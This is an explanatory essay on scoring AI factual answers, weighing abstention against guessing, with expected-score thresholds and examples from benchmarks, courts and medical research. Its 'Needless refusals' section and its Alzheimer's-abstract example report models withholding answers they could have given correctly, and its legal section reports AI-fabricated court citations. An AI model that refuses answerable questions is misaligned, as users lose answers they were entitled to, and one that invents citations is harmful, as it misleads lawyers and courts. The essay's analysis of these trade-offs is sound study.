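These scores are unlikely to come from memorised test answers. Part of the test is public, and across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

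Abstaining now also affects a score that developers advertise, because Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its main Intelligence Index. When Gemini 4 Argon caught up with GPT-6 Astra on that index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on both the index and AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Including AA-Omniscience in the index creates the kind of incentive OpenAI asked for, though it is still only one of nine tests.

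### Needless refusals

When a model abstains on a question it could have answered correctly, the user loses a correct answer. One way to estimate how often this happens is to tell the model to guess, then count the additional correct answers.

GPT-5-mini lost little by abstaining on SimpleQA. When researchers told it to guess, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so guessing would raise its score only if each error lost it less than about a tenth of the point earned by a correct answer.

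Claude Opus 4.5 withheld more correct answers. It abstained on 33% of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose by 9 percentage points when it was told to guess. If it answered every question when told to guess, about a quarter of the additional answers were right. At that rate, guessing raises the total score if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses less than about 0.4 points.

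A model can be right to withhold an answer that would have been correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If a model abstains on ten questions, each with a 60% chance of a correct answer, it withholds six correct answers and four wrong ones on average. Answering all ten would have scored 6 − 12 = −6 on average, so abstaining was the better choice. A refusal is needless only if the chance of being right was above the threshold where answering scores better than abstaining. The threshold is 75% in this example, but it depends on how much an error harms the person asking.

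An abstention can have a cost of its own too, for example when software can't process a refusal. If it costs $a$ points, answering is better whenever

$$p > \frac{L-a}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 3$ and $a = 1$, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. A benchmark that gives 0 for every abstention can't capture this difference.

### Partial and hedged answers

Besides answering in full or saying "I don't know", a model can leave out doubtful details, express uncertainty or ask for clarification, as Kalai and colleagues mention. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for any of these three options.

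A partial answer is useful when a model is more certain of some details than others. For example, a model might have a 95% chance of getting the year a bridge opened right, but only a 40% chance of getting the exact date right. If a correct full date earns 1 point, an error loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0, giving the full date has an expected score of 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. The year alone might earn only half a point, but its expected score is 0.475 − 0.15, or about +0.33, which is better than either giving the full date or abstaining.

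On AA-Omniscience, the model above would get the same net score for giving the year as for saying "I don't know", even though the year would be more useful to someone who needed only that.

Hedging keeps the whole answer and adds a warning, as in "I would guess 12 March, but I'm not sure". This can reduce the harm from an error if the reader checks the date. For example, if an error loses 9 points when stated plainly and 2 points when hedged, hedging lowers the confidence needed to justify answering from 90% to about 67%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would be worth giving with a hedge but not without one.

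Attaching a warning to a low-confidence answer helps only if readers pay attention to it. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be better to withhold such answers, especially from users who ignore warnings. Putting a warning on every answer would also be unhelpful, because readers couldn't tell which answers to check.

OpenAI wants tests to give partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. This is harder than subtracting points for errors, because a grader has to decide whether "probably" was justified. Kalai and colleagues kept to three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained) for simplicity, and say that evaluations should be able to handle hedged language.

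What users want is less clear. The preference data discussed earlier showed a slight bias against hedging, but people who rate a text don't suffer the consequences of acting on it. Someone comparing two replies may well prefer the confident one and later wish the model had abstained. Such ratings also don't show how many correct answers people would give up to avoid one error, which a developer would need to know to choose $L$.

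### When errors are expensive

The case for abstaining more is strongest when an error does serious harm and is hard to notice. Invented legal citations are a good example, because a made-up case can have a realistic name, court and date. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. More lawyers may have been using models and more people looking for the errors, so the increase doesn't show that models had become less reliable.

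One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations, or about $4,800 for each invention. If a correct citation saves a lawyer $100 worth of work, an invented one that leads to a similar penalty costs about 48 times what a correct one saves. The model should then give a citation only if it is at least about 98% likely to be right.

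If the lawyer instead spends $10 looking up each citation before filing, a correct one is worth $90 and an invented one wastes $10. The threshold falls to 10%, so it makes sense for the model to suggest even doubtful cases. The harm an error does depends heavily on whether anyone checks the answer, which the model usually can't tell from the question.

One reason for caution by default is that a user who receives an invented answer may not realise anything is wrong, whereas a user who receives an abstention can look elsewhere or ask for a guess. OpenAI's position that errors are worse than abstentions seems right for most factual questions asked by people who can't easily check the answer.

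### When a guess is useful

Jackson and colleagues, whose benchmark penalises wrong answers, make an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, so a failed attempt does little harm. They hold that factual information should never be made up, but a factual guess can also be easy to check.

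Sometimes making things up is part of the task. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a language model answered questions about scripted medical cases. Two reviewers counted details that weren't in the script as problematic hallucinations only if they were medically unreasonable. They also accepted "I don't have that information at the moment" if the script didn't contain the answer, but not if it did. Refusing to answer a question covered by the script would be no more useful to a student than giving a false answer.

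Caution can also hide useful evidence. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a language model classified research abstracts to help prioritise possible treatments for Alzheimer's disease, with instructions to rely only on the supplied text. Experts who reviewed 50 of its classifications found no fabrications but disagreed with nine. In all nine, the model labelled weak or indirect evidence "Neutral", while the experts considered it positive.

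The paper credits the instructions for this result, but it has no comparison to show that they made the difference. Finding no fabrications in a sample of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A model that produces few false leads is valuable, but the nine missed positives are a real loss in a search for treatments. An expert can reject a false lead after reading the paper, but may never read a promising paper that the model has marked as neutral.
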